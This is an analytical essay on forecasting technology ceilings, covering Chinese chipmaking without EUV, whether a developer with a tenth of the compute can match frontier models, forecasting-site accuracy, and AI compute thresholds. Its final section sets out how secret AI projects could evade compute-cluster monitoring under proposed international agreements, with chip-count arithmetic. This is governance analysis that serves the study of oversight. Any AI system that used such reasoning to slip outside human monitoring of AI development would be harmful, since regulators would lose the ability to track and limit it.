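Some claims are too broad for a single forecasting question. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), crowds are good at specific, near-term events and struggle with the large questions that policymakers ask. CSET therefore broke its scenarios for U.S.-China relations into outcomes that forecasters could check later, such as the level of trade between the two countries.

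In the second step, the probability that anyone will get past the ceiling starts near zero if the claim rests on a theorem or physical law, and much higher if it rests on engineering practice. For claims based on denied access, the starting probability can come from China's list of 35 chokepoint technologies. Between 5 and 26 percent of the remaining dependencies disappeared each year, depending on who counted, which comes to between 10 and 45 percent over two years.

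A list of routes to a technology should start from what the missing input does. RAND's Ying Yi Dang named five approaches China might take to making its own advanced chips: develop the equipment, work with foreign firms that the controls don't cover, recruit foreign engineers, reverse-engineer existing machines, or steal. All five are ways to get the machines or the knowledge to build them. SMIC's main route, multipatterning, is not on the list because it does the job of an EUV machine without one.

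To estimate the probability that a route will succeed, forecasters can split it into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. Each probability has to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, because a company that has solved one problem is more likely to solve the next. Splitting too finely also makes any route look unlikely, since seven stages at 80 percent each give 21 percent.

The fifth step needs a formula. Suppose that three routes have chances of 35, 10 and 10 percent. If they are independent,

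chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.10) = 47 percent

If the weaker routes succeed only when the strongest does, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 35 percent. Adding the three probabilities gives 55 percent, which is right only if no two routes could both succeed.

Most real cases lie between 35 and 47 percent, and forecasters can narrow the range by finding something that every route needs. Suppose all three routes need continued access to foreign spare parts, and the chance of keeping it is 50 percent. If access continues, each route's chance doubles, to 70, 20 and 20 percent, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 81 percent. Since access has only a 50 percent chance of continuing, the overall chance is half that, or 40 percent.

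The formula for independent routes also gives a higher probability when more routes are listed. Adding ten far-fetched routes at 5 percent each would raise the answer from 47 to 68 percent without any new evidence.

### A chip as dense as TSMC's N5, made without EUV

The claim is that nobody can match the density of N5, TSMC's 5-nanometre process, without EUV by the end of 2028. It becomes three forecasts:

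- Existence: by 31 December 2028, a laboratory finds a chip in a product on sale with at least 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre in a single layer, printed without EUV light from any source.
- Cost: a working chip costs no more than one and a half times its N5 equivalent.
- Volume: factories process at least 10,000 such wafers a month.

The words "in a single layer" matter, because two stacked layers of SMIC's N+3 process would pass easily.

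No physical law prevents SMIC from reaching N5. Ahmad and Wagner measured rows of transistors 228 nanometres high on N+3, down from 252 on the previous process, and the spacing between gates fell from 63 to 57. Together these changes raised density by about 22 percent, and SMIC needs about the same gain again to reach N5. The next step is harder because the second and third wiring layers would shrink to pitches of about 36 and 35 nanometres, finer than double patterning can print in practice. Both would probably need quadruple patterning, and each row would have space for fewer wires.

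SMIC took a little over two years to get from N+2 to N+3. If the next process takes as long, it will appear in early 2028. If it takes 50% longer, it will miss the deadline by a few months.

The probabilities in this table are assumptions, and someone with better information should replace them.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| SMIC aims for this density instead of a smaller step | 70% |
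| If so, it gets enough working chips to sell them by late 2028 | 60% |
| If so, a laboratory finds one before the deadline | 85% |
| Route 1: SMIC's next process (the product of the three) | About 35% |
| Route 2: another Chinese factory gets there | 10% |
| Route 3: a different printing method, or a route nobody has listed | 10% |

Route 2 is possible because SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. It isn't independent of route 1, because both factories would start from the same process and both rely on imported DUV machines that need regular servicing. A figure of about 40 percent allows for this overlap. It is near the top of the chokepoint list's suggested two-year range of 10 to 45 percent, which is reasonable for a company that already has a working process and a government willing to pay.

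Meeting the cost and volume tests is less likely, since SMIC's 5-nanometre process already costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. If one success in four meets the cost test, the probability of meeting it is 10 percent.

The figures for production volume are poor. Two reports collected by the Improve the News Foundation (2026) differ threefold on how many advanced wafers China makes a month. Nikkei Asia put output at less than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, while FinancialContent put SMIC's capacity alone at 60,000 in late 2025. If three in ten successes reach 10,000 wafers a month, the volume forecast has a probability of 12 percent.

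TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so a Chinese equivalent at the end of 2028 would be eight years behind. If the chance of success is the same in each two-year period, the probability of a Chinese equivalent rises from 40 percent by the end of 2028 to 64 percent by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

The best evidence to watch for is a denser SMIC process in a Huawei phone by the end of 2027. Suppose the chance of seeing one by then is 70 percent if the forecast will come true and 25 percent if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the estimate would rise from 40 to 65 percent if one appears and fall to 21 percent if none does. A ban on servicing foreign machines would also lower the estimate.

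Announcements of new machines should count for much less than their use in production. The AI Futures Project advises forecasters to watch whether Chinese chipmakers put domestic machines into their factories and produce wafers with them, whereas UBS cited a surge in Chinese patents as a sign of progress, according to TrendForce.

### A tenth of the compute and one year

One example is the claim that a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute cannot match today's best model within a year. The best public model in early December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, judged by the Artificial Analysis index. The existence forecast is that such a developer will release a model by 5 December 2027 that scores at least as high on the same version of that index. The version matters because revising the index can change the gap by several points.

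The three main routes are better methods, more chips and distillation. The formula for combining routes doesn't work here, because each route closes part of the same gap. A follower who would fail with any one route alone could still succeed with all three, so forecasters have to multiply the sizes of the effects first and then work out the probability that the combined effect closes the gap.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

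- Algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year as a central estimate. The uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.85 and 42 times, close to Ho and colleagues' full range of 1 to 50.
- Training and testing take three months, which leaves nine for methods to improve.
- Distillation either cuts the gap threefold or does nothing, with even odds.
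- The follower's chips either stay the same or double.

With the same chips and no distillation, the follower must close a tenfold gap in nine months. Methods would have to improve 21.5-fold per year (10^(12/9)), and the chance of that is 14 percent. If distillation cuts the gap to 3.3-fold, a fivefold yearly improvement is enough, and the chance is 56 percent.

| Follower's chips | Distillation fails | Distillation works | Even odds |
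|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 14% | 56% | 35% |
| Double | 38% | 82% | 60% |

The result depends heavily on the yearly gain. With the same chips, the probability falls from 35 percent to 19 percent if the central estimate is a 3-fold gain per year, and rises to 62 percent if it is 16-fold.

Chinese developers' record suggests that 35 percent is too low, since they trailed by only 7 months on average between 2023 and 2025 with roughly a ninth of America's compute. But scaling01 expected them to need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, and the American lead grew in the autumn of 2026. About 50 percent is a fair compromise.

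The volume forecast is much simpler. A developer with a tenth of the chips and equally efficient models can serve about a tenth as many users, so matching the leader's model would not let it match the leader's business. The evidence to watch is whether American companies stop distillation and whether the follower's data centres grow.

### When to discount a claim very little

A claimed ceiling deserves a probability close to 1 if it follows from a theorem whose premises hold, because the only remaining doubt is whether someone has applied the theorem to the wrong case. For example, nobody will achieve perfect secrecy with a key shorter than the message. Forecasters should still ask whether the people pursuing the technology need what the theorem forbids, since most users of codes do not need perfect secrecy.

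Claims about volume are also strong when they rest on countable machines. Even if China's manufacturer made twice the 20 immersion machines it plans for 2027, it would make less than a third of the 130 a year that James gives for ASML. But the count must include every source. Chinese factories can still buy one type of ASML immersion machine, the NXT:1980Di, so a forecast based on domestic machines alone would be too low.

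A claimed ceiling is also more likely to hold over a short period. A 40 percent chance of a breakthrough over two years is about 2 percent in any one month, if it is spread evenly. A forecaster who has become sceptical of experts may forget this and overestimate the chance of a breakthrough in the next few months.

### Workarounds that do not come free

People who doubt a claimed ceiling make the opposite mistake when they assume that a workaround will arrive on schedule and cost nothing. Official targets encourage that assumption. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that the technical plan for Made in China 2025, a government industrial programme, called for China to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The first reports of domestic immersion machines in production came in July 2026, at least a year and a half late.

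Prototypes can mislead for even longer. The Shanghai company SMEE built a 90-nanometre lithography machine in 2011 but, according to the AI Futures Project, has not sold any commercially. An earlier SMEE machine brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest. Investors also react strongly to early news. By James's account, the report of five Chinese immersion machines cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion.

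Vague wording can obscure the same gap between a prototype and a product. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project pointed out that ASML's machines fit that description from 2006 to 2019, so the prediction could come true more than a decade before China mass-produced chips with EUV.

In AI, the workaround is usually algorithmic efficiency, which forecasters extrapolate as if it needed no further input. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency improves more slowly when the growth of experimental compute slows. If the exponential growth rate of that compute halved, a sixfold yearly efficiency gain would become 2.4-fold (the square root of 6), and a tenfold gap would take 31 months to close instead of 15. Applied to OpenAI's spending plans, the model puts the date at which AI completes month-long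 software tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend does.

### What forecasting websites have recorded

Forecasting websites show how well people without a stake in the outcome have judged such questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

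The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd did well on a question about Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) but was less accurate on trade and sales. For *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), 60 forecasters gave a 3 percent chance that the company would add a lithography machine to its website that year, and it did not. For *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports*, the crowd gave only a 13 percent chance to the range that contained the true 2021 figure for chipmaking equipment, $44.4 billion. For *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips*, it gave about a 31 percent chance that chips of 28 nanometres or smaller would make up less than 10 percent of revenue, and the result was 15.11 percent.

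Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, correctly doubted rapid progress. Manifold's *China produces 3nm chips before 2027?* lists a related market in which traders saw a 9 percent chance of a Chinese chip of 5 nanometres or less by the end of 2024. Traders gave SMIC an 11 percent chance of reaching 3 nanometres before 2026.

The most revealing forecasts are about transistor density. The threshold in Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater* (2023) is 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. Forecasters gave this a 75 percent chance in July 2025 and 79 percent late that year. By June 2026 they had cut it to 21 percent, according to the list of related questions in Metaculus' *Will any Chinese semiconductor foundry have 20% or more global semiconductor market*. They probably did so because laboratories had by then examined N+3, which has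 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre.

| Question | Website | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE lists a new machine in 2022 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Chinese equipment imports fall in the correct range, 2021 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 13% | Yes | 0.76 |
| SMIC's share from 28 nm or smaller is below 10%, 2021 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 31% | No | 0.10 |
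| Chinese high-volume immersion machine before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 37% | None reported | 0.14 |
| Chinese chip of 5 nm or less by end of 2024 | Manifold | 9% | No | 0.01 |
| SMIC at 3 nm before 2026 | Manifold | 11% | No | 0.01 |
| Density above 150 million by 2027, forecast in late 2025 | Metaculus | 79% | Not reached by early December 2026 | 0.62 if it stays unreached |
| The same, forecast in June 2026 | Metaculus | 21% | Same | 0.04 if it stays unreached |

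These are simple Brier scores for single forecasts. RAND never scored its immersion question, and for the two questions with several possible ranges, the table treats one range as a yes-or-no question. Eight forecasts with a few dozen participants each can't establish how accurate such crowds are, but the errors were in both directions. The density forecasters expected too much of SMIC, while the revenue forecasters put almost a third of their probability on a result that was too low.

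Metaculus forecasters were far more confident that a Chinese fab would reach volume production on a process with a small number in its name, whatever its density. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at &lt;N nm nodes* (2023) shows 99 percent for 5 nanometres or less before 2030, and the figure was still 93 percent in June 2026. Spreading the 40 percent estimate for N5 density evenly over time gives 54 percent by the same date. Much of the difference may arise because the Metaculus test is looser, since manufacturers choose the names of their own processes.

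Crowds and specialists disagree most about EUV. In Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), the median forecast in 2025 was November 2027. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave a 45 percent chance that a Chinese machine would expose at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that China would use EUV in volume production before 2033. The AI Futures Project's range for commercial production begins in 2037. If the specialists are right, the 87 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.76.

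RAND also compared its crowd with a panel of experts who discussed the lithography questions in a workshop. *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the study, says the experts were slightly more accurate. This is thin evidence, because the study appeared in May 2026 and the questions concerned 2026 and 2030.

In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) gave a 71 percent chance that, if any Chinese company has trained a frontier model before 2027, one will have done so mainly on Chinese chips. The answer will depend on what counts as a frontier model and on whether anyone can verify which chips a company used.

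### Compute thresholds as ceilings

Training-compute thresholds in AI law amount to claims that a dangerous model needs at least a certain amount of compute to train. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set one at 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). These thresholds have no end date, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

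If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later. If efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take 4 × 10^24. Both figures are below the European and American thresholds. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends for large developers, offsets 15 months of progress at the higher rate and 25 months at the lower.

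Over time, a fixed compute threshold also covers more models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" because some large models are harmless and some small ones are harmful.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside the rules because they relied only on a 10^26 threshold for training compute. He wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

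Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of on compute. Companies would agree not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it falls when methods improve. But Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own figures in reply, noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

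Anthropic's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP also started an argument about international agreements. backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for proposals that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use it. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A allows for, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

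The arithmetic supports the worry. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 93 million H100-hours, so 10,600 H100s could finish it in a year. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about sixty times that number. After another year of sixfold progress, about 1,800 chips could train an equally good model in the same time. A secret project would normally also need chips for experiments, but under Plan A it could read about the methods instead.

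Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos series, may be among the exceptions. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. How much this helps depends on which capabilities are dangerous. At a sixfold yearly gain, a factor of three in compute takes only about seven months to close, so Nesov's correction would only delay the problem for inspectors.

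Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose replacing the limit on single runs with a requirement that companies log all their computing work. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's compute used for research on new capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent. They think that a basic version of the logging would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could hold the error to about 6 percent. Unlike a limit on run size, logging would cover the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But it would cover only participating companies, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute.
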